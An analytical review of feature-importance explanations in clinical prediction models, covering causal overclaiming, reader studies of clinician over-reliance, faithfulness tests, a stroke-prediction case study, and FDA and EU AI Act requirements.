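*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* warns that readers often mistake important features for causes of disease, and that authors may unintentionally describe them as causes. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of sepsis models in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Most gave an overall ranking of features, and few connected the explanation to treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour.

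A single sentence can move from a claim about prediction to a claim about cause. *Compare the prognosis of pancreatic cancer patients with different treatment modalities* says that SHAP values reveal how features affect the model's predictions, "thereby clarifying their role in different outcomes". The SHAP calculation supports only the claim about predictions. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* suggests that interpretability "can transform statistical predictions into clinical insights" and gives an example in which sedative use is among the most influential predictors. This probably reflects the fact that sedated patients tend to be very ill, which their doctors already knew when they sedated them.

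Other papers include a proper disclaimer, but the surrounding text weakens it. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, which combines CT and clinical data after a brain haemorrhage, states that SHAP does not infer causality and that the results can only generate hypotheses. However, this disclaimer appears in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis".

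*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* studies users of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It warns that the top predictors may only be markers of severity or of complex treatment. It also suggests that the models, once further validated, may help plan treatment for individual patients. But predicting who will respond poorly to a drug doesn't show who should take something else, because a patient with a 30% chance of reaching the target on a GLP-1 drug may have only a 10% chance on the alternative.

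A reviewer can ask authors to match each claim to the evidence it needs:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model relied heavily on lactate" | A score for this model, with the method and baseline stated |
| "Lactate improves the prediction of death" | Accuracy in new patients, with and without lactate |
| "High lactate contributes to death" | A study designed to estimate the effect of lactate |
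| "Lowering lactate would save lives" | A trial, or an observational study designed like one, of a specific way of lowering it |

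## Test what clinicians do with the scores

Suppose a model wrongly predicts heart failure in a patient with kidney failure. An importance chart accurately shows that the natriuretic peptide level and the diuretic prescription raised the prediction most. Kidney failure can explain both, but they are also typical of heart failure, so the chart makes the wrong prediction more convincing. A faithful score can therefore still harm a doctor's decision, because it shows what influenced the prediction but not whether the prediction is right.

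A score can also convince doctors without accurately reflecting how the model works. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) refined the explanations for a model that recommends insulin doses. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and engineers added medical rules to the calculation until the experts agreed that the results fitted medical common sense. These rules constrain only the explanations and don't change the dosing model. If the model recommended more insulin when blood glucose fell, such a rule could hide this from doctors.

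### Trust, agreement, accuracy and the rejection of errors

Studies report four measures: stated trust (what clinicians say about a model), agreement (how often their answers match its predictions), diagnostic accuracy (how often their answers are right), and the ability to reject errors (how often they are right when the model is wrong). Only diagnostic accuracy and the ability to reject errors bear directly on patient safety.

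A trust score can be high even when most clinicians have reservations about the model. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* reports a 100% trust score for a model that combines clinical data with MRI. That score counts conditional trust the same as full trust: 20% of the specialists asked trusted the model fully, and 80% trusted it conditionally.

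Doctors who agree with a model equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no diagnoses right. One doctor agrees with all 80 correct predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Another agrees with 70 correct predictions and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the model 90 times, but the first doctor makes 90 correct diagnoses and the second makes 70.

Accuracy is much more useful, but it depends on how often the model was wrong during the study. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor who always follows it is right 80% of the time. A second doctor, who is right in 64 of those 80 cases and in 16 of the 20 where the model is wrong, is also right 80% of the time. If a new scanner doubles the model's errors to 40 in 100, the first doctor's accuracy falls to 60% and the second's stays at 80%.

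A study that includes only correct predictions can't measure this difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it considered only correct advice. When the advice is always correct, any display that leads people to follow it more often also improves their accuracy.

### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens to clinicians' diagnoses when a model is wrong. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without heatmaps. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive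 pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
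| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is still possible, but even 7.2 points would offset less than two thirds of the harm.

The heatmaps did contain evidence that the biased models' predictions were unreliable. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its explanation highlighted low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that linked excess weight to heart failure, and its heatmap highlighted body fat. To use this evidence, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted tissue was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was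 unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without relying on the model. Even the first step is difficult on a chest X-ray, because the ribs lie over the lungs.

### Explanations in words

A written explanation is easier to understand than a heatmap, but that can make a wrong prediction more persuasive. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the model was right about ten of them. The participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or a text by a language model. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

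| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped people more when the model was right also harmed their performance more when it was wrong. Written explanations worked mainly by making people follow the model more often. They had the best average result (+7.7 points, compared with +4.8 for the prediction alone) because the model was right five times out of six.

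The study's 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin condition in their own words. Without AI, their first answer was right for only 11.5% of images. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them.

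This evidence of resilience is weaker than it looks, because doctors who get about one image in nine right have little accuracy to lose, even if they copy every wrong prediction. The rate at which they switched to the model's wrong diagnosis would be more informative. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students did the same task and relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong.

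Written explanations did have one clear benefit for the doctors, which was a better sense of when they might be wrong. The correlation between the doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, wrote the explanations, and newer models may write ones that are more accurate, more persuasive or both.

### What an explanation adds to the prediction

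In many studies, most of the benefit to clinicians comes from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. This experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

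In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found a similar pattern among ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw which training images the model had matched. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. Ten participants are too few to rule out a useful effect of the explanations. The clinicians also completed the stages in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

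The study separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. One of its measures of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and the clinician then settles on 213, the weight is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight in the study was 0.65 before the explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change.

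High reliance can be good or bad, so Nicolson and colleagues also compare the clinician's accuracy with the model's. Over-reliance means relying on the model when it was less accurate than the clinician, and under-reliance means not relying on it when it was more accurate. When clinicians saw explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance, so these clinicians would mostly have done better by following the model more often.

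The averages hide large differences between clinicians. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

Experience did matter in the insulin study. With the explained system, junior clinicians became more confident and chose doses more accurately. Senior clinicians also became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

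### Clinicians reading importance charts

SHAP charts are popular with clinicians, partly because they confirm what clinicians already believe. In the interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular staff felt that SHAP explanations matched their experience. One clinician approved of a chart because the natriuretic peptide came first, as the clinician had expected. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but a short explanation usually cleared up this kind of confusion.

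Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians SHAP charts and two other types of explanation for a model that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. The model used clinical data, laboratory values and chest X-ray findings. Each clinician judged ten cases, half of them with a wrong prediction. The clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity and agreed with the predictions 86% of the time.

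The clinicians therefore accepted most of the wrong predictions. They agreed in 86 of 100 judgements, and at most 50 of those agreements can have been with correct predictions, so they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. However, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision at the time, which may not always have been the best one. The study also can't show whether the clinicians would have agreed less without explanations, because every case came with them.

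Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for measuring how it affected their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared intensive-care doctors' prescriptions with no advice, with advice from colleagues, with an AI recommendation alone, and with an AI recommendation plus feature importance. Nicolson and colleagues report that the doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

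In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors as each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and vasopressors. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe AI advice than to safe advice, so they evidently noticed that something was odd. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe, which is when an explanation should be most useful.

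### Judging a score by whether it looks right

Clinicians can judge whether a score is plausible, but they can't tell by looking at it whether it is faithful to the model. *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict death in intensive care from clinical notes, vital signs and other measurements. A final-year medical student marked the text that supported the outcome in 200 cases. The overlap between these marks and the words with the highest importance scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match.

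Masking the 15 highest-scoring words lowered a text model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.73, while masking 15 random words left it almost unchanged. The scores were therefore at least partly faithful to the model, even though they looked wrong to a human reader.

Some of the mismatches are useful warnings, although one student's marks are a limited standard. The student marked "no melena" (no black stools, which are a sign of internal bleeding), but the scores highlighted only "melena". Either the model did not use the word "no" or the scores did not reflect that it had. In another test, removing height and weight lowered a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.78, although the team's medical expert considered both irrelevant. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that changes in weight may reflect fluid balance. Both values were often missing and filled with defaults, so the fact that they were missing may also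 have been informative.

The neurosurgeons in the brain-tumour study judged heatmaps in a similar way. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap was completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the prediction depending on whether the map looked plausible. One surgeon gave a map 75 out of 100. It located the tumour well on the FLAIR sequence, but the surgeon would have preferred it to emphasise contrast-enhanced T1, the sequence that surgeon relies on most. If the model did rely on FLAIR, the map deserved full marks for faithfulness.

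The surgeons' ratings poorly predicted which methods were faithful. They gave SmoothGrad the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1, but it scored only 0.03 in the test with artificial tumours. Guided Grad-CAM, which came second in that test, was rated only 0.1. The comparison is rough because the surgeons saw maps for only a few scans, and those maps came from a different network. Still, a developer who relied on doctors' opinions of which map looked best could easily have picked one of the least faithful methods.

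### Should validation carry the weight instead?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. An explanation is an approximation with its own errors, and the doctor can't check it at the bedside. A heatmap also doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area the model used, so the doctor will tend to assume it was the one a doctor would have used.

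They would rely on thorough testing at the original hospital and elsewhere, which they call "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). Doctors already prescribe some drugs on this basis. Trials have shown that paracetamol relieves pain, although researchers still don't fully understand how.

One reply is that explanations help people find errors that validation misses. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, argues that SHAP and similar methods support discussion of individual cases and can expose implausible behaviour. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model is a good example of such an error, because testing at the same hospitals would only have confirmed it.

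This is consistent with the experiments on clinicians, because the people who found such errors worked under very different conditions. The researchers who exposed the COVID-19 corner markers studied many images, edited them and reran the model, while a doctor on a ward has one patient, one chart and a few minutes. Explanations therefore seem much better suited to developers and auditors than to a doctor checking a single prediction. Clinicians may not even think of them as an auditing tool. In the survey by Jin and colleagues, five of the six neurosurgeons said they would look at a heatmap when they doubted a prediction, and five said they would use one to verify a prediction, but none said they would use one to check that the model was fair and unbiased.

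Another reply is that patients are owed reasons. A patient who is refused a scan because a model rated the risk as low can reasonably ask why. Bergomi et al. and He et al. also say that European Union law requires explanations, though neither paper is a legal analysis. The patient's claim is strong, but an importance chart meets only part of it. "Your age and blood results lowered the estimate" describes the calculation. The patient is also entitled to know how often the model is wrong for similar people, which validation can show, and why the doctor thought it right to follow the model in this case, which only the doctor can explain.

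Even a well-validated model will be wrong about some patients. A hospital can test whether a feature-importance chart helps doctors recognise those patients.

### A test that a hospital can run

The test should use past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, so that a mistake harms nobody. It should compare the decisions clinicians make when they see only the prediction with those they make when they also see the score. Comparing prediction plus score with no AI at all would mix the score's effect with the prediction's.

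1. **Choose the cases.** Include many that the model got wrong, starting with its real errors on local patients. Add planted errors, such as another patient's creatinine result or an X-ray with a chest drain but no collapsed lung. Run the model on the faulty data so that the chart is the one clinicians would really see.
2. **Mix the order.** Tell participants that some predictions are wrong, but not which ones or how many. Bergomi and colleagues showed the correct predictions first, which could have built up trust before the errors appeared.
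3. **Record a first answer.** Each clinician gives a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing the model's output, then a final answer afterwards.
4. **Randomise the display.** For each case, chance decides whether the clinician sees the chart, and nobody sees the same case twice. A small extra group can receive another patient's chart. If it persuades them as much as the right one, they are responding to the presence of a chart and not to its content.

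For a yes/no diagnosis, the hospital can then calculate over-reliance:

over-reliance = right first answers that became wrong / all right first answers where the model was wrong

In a hypothetical example, clinicians give 400 answers with each display, and the model is wrong in 120 of each 400. The clinicians' first answers are right 75% of the time, and none of them changes a right answer when the model agrees with it.

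| Result | Prediction only | Prediction and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected when the model was right | 42 of 70 (60%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Right first answers lost when the model was wrong (over-reliance) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Final accuracy when the model was right | 90% | 95% |
| Final accuracy when the model was wrong | 52.5% | 37.5% |

The model is wrong in 30% of the test cases, so the hospital needs to adjust the results to the error rate it expects in practice. If the expected rate is 10%, final accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 52.5 = 86.3% with the prediction alone and 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 37.5 = 89.3% with the chart. The chart improves average accuracy at this rate despite the higher over-reliance. The two displays give equal accuracy when the model is wrong 25% of the time, and above that rate the chart lowers it.

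The hospital also has to consider which errors matter most. If the chart prevents unnecessary follow-up scans but causes missed cancers, leaving it out may be better even at an error rate of 10%.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. Here the difference in over-reliance is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 if every answer is treated as independent. The real interval is wider, because each clinician answers many times and several clinicians see the same case. Each clinician's results are also worth reporting, because the ten clinicians in the ultrasound study responded very differently from one another.

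A few questions at the end can test whether participants understood the chart. For example, does a high score for lactate mean that lowering lactate would help the patient? Did this patient have the scan that appears in the chart? Clinicians who wrongly answer yes need either training or a different display.

Asking participants for their own answer before they see the model's prediction may itself reduce over-reliance. Xu and colleagues found that showing the prediction first usually increased the share of people who were right only when the model was right, although final accuracy was about the same. If the hospital's software will show the prediction immediately, the test should do the same for some participants and compare their accuracy with the others' on cases where the model is wrong. Participants in a test also expect errors and have time to look for them, so over-reliance is probably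 higher on a busy ward than in the test.

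## Set the evidence to require before clinical use

A hospital that has run a reader test knows how its clinicians respond to a chart. It still needs separate evidence on whether the model predicts well and on whether the chart describes the model correctly.

To validate a model, researchers compare its predictions with patient outcomes. They measure the AUC at hospitals that supplied no training data, check calibration, and test whether the model improves decisions. None of these checks involves the importance scores. If a vendor changed the SHAP baseline from the average patient to zero, the predictions and the AUC would stay the same, but the importance charts could look very different.

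Validating the scores doesn't validate the model either. A perfectly faithful score for the COVID-19 model would have shown that it relied partly on corner markers, but the model would still have done badly at another hospital. A hospital therefore needs evidence for both the scores and the model when it adopts a model and whenever the vendor retrains it. If the vendor changes only the explanation software, only the scores need retesting.

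### How to test a score

The randomisation check used for heatmaps also works for relative weights. If imaging's relative weight is still about 57% after the developer randomises the trained network, the figure probably reflects the number of features or the scale of the encoders' outputs, not anything the model learned. Sarpong and Commey describe a second version, in which the developer trains the model on shuffled outcomes and checks that the scores change. A score that fails either check shouldn't support claims about what the model learned.

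A faithfulness test checks whether predictions change by the amounts the scores imply. Suppose the image's score is +0.30 for one patient and +0.02 for another. When the developer replaces their images with those of similar patients, the predictions fall by 0.20 and 0.04. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the implied and actual changes, here (0.10² + 0.02²) / 2 = 0.0052. Its square root gives a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

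A correct score can still produce such a gap. In the four-prediction example used to compare scoring methods, the image's Shapley value was 0.40, but removing the image lowered the predicted risk by 0.60. The gap of 0.20 arises because the Shapley formula gives half of the joint effect to the clinical data. For Shapley values, it is fairer to check whether patients with larger image scores also show larger changes in predicted risk when the image is removed. The test should also replace the image with something different from the replacement used to calculate the score, or it will mostly check the software's arithmetic.

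One faithfulness measure is not enough. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. A more demanding test removes the highest-scoring inputs, retrains the model, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing random inputs. Retraining avoids testing the model on inputs unlike its training data, but it takes much more computing time.

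Haufe and colleagues object that a misleading score can pass even these tests. Removing a suppressor, such as the breakfast record in the diabetes example, makes predictions worse, so a method that highlights breakfast appears faithful. It is faithful to the model, but a clinician can't learn from the test whether breakfast is related to diabetes.

### Data with a known answer

With artificial data, researchers can compare scores with the truth. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 64-pixel images. A signal that differed between two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left,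 even though the upper right contained no information about the class.

The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured how well each scoring method ranked the class-related pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right, but permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. SHAP did moderately well. The best methods, which measure how each input varies with the model's output, came close to 1.

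The upper right corner is a suppressor, meaning that the classifiers use it even though it carries no information about the label on its own, so permutation importance didn't misdescribe them by highlighting it. A known-answer test therefore has to specify whether the score should measure how the model responds to a feature or how informative the feature is about the label. The digit experiment by Hasić and colleagues tested response, since each classifier needed only the image or only the text, while the test by Wilming and colleagues tested information.

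A developer can build a test of this kind from a hospital's own records:

1. Keep the real scans, laboratory values and drug records, but shuffle the scans between patients so that they no longer overlap with the other data.
2. Replace the real outcome with an artificial one calculated from the laboratory values alone.
3. Retrain the model and calculate the relative weights.
4. Repeat with an outcome that depends only on a measurement from the scan, such as lesion size, and then with one that depends on both.

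Suppose imaging gets a weight of 15% in a test where only the laboratory values matter. A weight of 20% in the real model would then be weak evidence that imaging contributes anything. The 15% may still be faithful to the test model, because an overfitted model can respond to useless images. The developer can check by swapping the images again and seeing whether the predictions change. Haufe and colleagues point out that artificial data can expose a faulty method but can't fully validate a good one, because no simulation covers everything in real data.

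### Minimum evidence for each use

How much evidence to require depends on what the hospital will do with the score:

| Intended use | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the scores | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Accuracy in patients outside the training data | Full description of the method, a randomisation check, a second method or baseline, and an experiment to confirm each suspicion | An experiment confirms that the model depends on a shortcut or on data recorded after the time of prediction |
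| Explaining one prediction to a clinician | AUC and calibration at outside hospitals and on local patients, plus evidence that the model improves decisions | All of the above, plus faithfulness and known-answer tests, stability, correct handling of missing inputs, and a reader test that includes wrong predictions | The chart presents unmeasured data as findings, or causes more harmful errors than it prevents |
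| Dropping a test | Ablation and decision curves with confidence intervals, overall and in subgroups, then a prospective comparison of care with and without the test | None, because a score can't justify this decision | The interval includes a loss above the limit set in advance, or doctors need the test for another purpose |
| Choosing a treatment | A randomised trial, or an observational study designed to estimate the treatment's effect | None, for the same reason | The only argument is a prediction or a score |

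Scores need the most testing when clinicians will see them at the bedside, where nobody has time to check them. An auditor can tolerate some false leads because they test each one with an experiment. Better validation of a score doesn't help with deciding whether to drop a test or which treatment to choose, because even a perfectly faithful score describes only the model.

For a bedside chart, stability means the scores barely change when the software repeats the calculation with new random samples, or when an input changes trivially, such as creatinine going from 1.10 to 1.11 mg/dL. Variation between training runs matters less here because the hospital uses one fixed model. To check how the chart handles missing inputs, the developer should hide each data type in turn, as well as the common combinations, and make sure the chart never shows a result for a test the patient didn't have.

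The hospital can show the prediction without the feature-importance chart if the model passes and only the chart fails, but no chart can justify using a model that fails.

### A published case: stroke risk from paper ECGs

*Integration of clinical data with scanned ECGs using deep learning methods* (Yu, Azariah and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts stroke within one year in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots. The model combines scanned paper electrocardiograms (ECGs) with about 20 clinical items from KERALA-AF, a patient registry in southern India. Of 631 patients, 25 had a stroke. The researchers trained the model on 441 patients and evaluated it on the other 190, ten of whom had a stroke.

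They then shuffled each data type among the 190 patients and recorded the fall in AUC. The ECG images accounted for 57.1% of the total fall and the clinical data for 42.9%. Among the clinical items, AST (a liver enzyme) ranked first, followed by diastolic blood pressure, heart rate and systolic blood pressure.

The published sensitivities and specificities can be converted into numbers of patients:

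| Model | AUC (95% interval) | Strokes found (of 10) | False alarms (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG and clinical data, neural network | 0.816 (0.704–0.914) | 3 | 1 |
| Clinical data, logistic regression | 0.766 (0.655–0.863) | 6 | 45 |
| Clinical data, random forest | 0.711 (0.487–0.906) | 4 | 2 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the usual stroke score | 0.666 (0.460–0.842) | 0 | 0 |

The study gives good evidence that the combined model ranks these patients better than chance. It also indicates that both data types helped the trained network rank them, since its AUC fell when either one was shuffled.

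It doesn't establish that ECGs improve the prediction. Yu and colleagues call the improvement significant in the abstract, but the comparison with logistic regression gave P = 0.38, which implies a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −0.06 to 0.16. They acknowledge this later in the paper and attribute it to the small number of strokes. The combined model is also a neural network, while the clinical-only models are not, so any gain could come from the type of model rather than the ECGs. The researchers stopped training when the "validation loss" stopped improving. If they measured this loss on the same 190 patients, the AUC of 0.816 is too high.

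The paper doesn't give the drops in AUC behind the ECGs' 57.1% share. Drops of 0.20 for the ECGs and 0.15 for the clinical data would produce it, but so would drops of 0.04 and 0.03. With ten strokes, each stroke patient determines a tenth of the AUC. If the drops were 0.20 and 0.15, and shuffling the ECG images moved one more or one fewer stroke patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the ECG share could be anywhere from 40% to 67%. Yu and colleagues read the split as a sign that ECGs contribute slightly more "unique signal", but they didn't retrain the network without the ECGs. A retrained network might use the clinical data to recover much of the lost AUC.

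The liver enzyme AST and blood pressure ranked high although they barely differed between patients who had a stroke and those who didn't. Median AST was 32 U/L in the stroke group and 30 U/L in the other group (P = 0.46), and median blood pressure was 130/80 in both. Sex ranked lower although it differed far more, with women making up 92% of the patients with strokes and 52% of the rest. The ranking may be mostly noise from ten strokes. AST and blood pressure could also be suppressors, or matter only in combination with other inputs. Sex may rank low because an ECG can reveal it, in which case some of the ECGs' 57.1% reflects information about sex.

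Yu and colleagues suggest that high AST reflects liver congestion from heart failure, and they sensibly warn against treating it as a cause of stroke. They also note that an earlier analysis highlighted liver markers, but that analysis used the same registry, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The scanned ECGs came from 53 centres with different machines and print layouts, and the researchers take the high AUC as evidence that the model is robust to this variation. A random split can't show that, because the same centres can supply both training and test patients. The model might have learned which layouts belong to centres with more strokes. The researchers also excluded 1,182 of the 1,813 patients with scans (65%), apparently because of poor image quality, so the results may not apply to most of the paper ECGs that a clinic would scan.

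**Treatment.** Doctors use stroke risk to decide who should take an anticoagulant, but many of these patients were already taking one. Strokes occurred in 5.1% of patients on warfarin and 2.7% of the others, probably because doctors prescribe it to patients at higher risk. A low prediction for a patient on warfarin could reflect the drug's benefit, so it would not be a reason to stop the drug.

These analyses would settle most of the open questions:

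- **Retrain the same network without ECGs and without clinical data,** many times, and report the difference in AUC with an interval. Yu and colleagues chose not to train an ECG-only model because doctors never judge an ECG without the patient's history. That is a fair point about practice, but the comparison would show how much the two data types overlap.
- **Use far more strokes.** If the true gain is 0.05, detecting it with 80% power would take about 100 strokes in the test set, or about 1,900 patients. The earlier analysis of the registry had only 83 strokes in total, so the team would need data from elsewhere.
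- **Test on centres left out of training,** and check whether the image features reveal the centre or the patient's sex.
- **Report the raw falls in AUC with intervals,** for shuffling among all patients and among patients of similar age and the same sex from the same centre.
- **Retrain without AST and blood pressure,** and plot how the prediction changes as each one varies.
- **Report calibration and decision curves.** The training procedure gave extra weight to strokes, which often makes predicted risks too high.

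For now, the scores are useful for auditing, because auditors can use them to decide what to investigate. They don't meet the minimum evidence standard for use in a bedside chart, and they can't justify dropping a test or changing a patient's anticoagulant.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, has 27 main items. Researchers who follow it describe their data, how they built the model, its performance, including calibration, and how users should handle poor-quality or missing inputs. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Both tools cover the model and its predictions, so a study could satisfy every item and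 still include an importance chart that nobody had tested.

The July 2026 checklist by Sarpong and Commey fills part of this gap. They ask authors to report the details needed to identify a score, at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one measure of stability, and to state which known failures could affect their results. In their credit-risk example, the authors would state that two inputs have a correlation of 0.71 and that marginal Shapley values may understate their joint effect.

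The checklist requires more than TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI, but no journal or regulator has to enforce it. It also sets no pass mark. The credit-risk example reports an infidelity of 0.012 with no indication of whether that is good enough for any purpose. The checklist covers only local scores, so it does not apply to a global figure such as the 57.1% for ECGs. A hospital that adopts it should add known-answer tests, tests with missing inputs and the reader test.

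### What US guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much decision-support software as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026, explains the four legal criteria that software for health professionals must meet to be exempt. One is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms. A multimodal model that analyses scans or paper ECGs is therefore a device.

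The FDA's advice on explanations concerns another criterion, that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A model that used only laboratory results and medication lists might qualify. For such software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the development data and the validation results. It also recommends telling clinicians when a patient's data are missing, corrupted or unexpected, which would help prevent an absent scan from appearing as a finding in a chart.

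Urgent decisions don't qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and tend to over-rely on automated advice under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance also excluded them, but under the criterion on supporting recommendations.

Developers can follow all of this advice without showing any importance scores. If they do show them, the FDA doesn't recommend testing whether the scores are faithful. It mentions usability testing, but clinicians can find a wrong chart easy to use. The guidance also doesn't set out what evidence regulated devices need, including the models that combine images with other data.

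### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it. Neither article requires importance scores or a test of their faithfulness.

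These duties don't apply to medical models yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties will now apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. They will apply sooner, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage.

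Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only the uses in Annex III, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A typical diagnostic model is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so patients would usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

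Some patients may have such a right under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. But the GDPR right mainly covers automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which are uncommon in a doctor's care. It is therefore too broad to claim that EU law requires explanations of clinical AI. Even where the right exists, a patient could receive a clear explanation based on an unfaithful score.

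Technical standards could eventually set a test for explanations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development. Until a standard covers explanations, a hospital can put its own requirements in the purchase contract, such as the right to run the model on edited inputs, a maximum faithfulness error measured on the hospital's own patients, and notice of any change to the model, the baseline or the explanation software.
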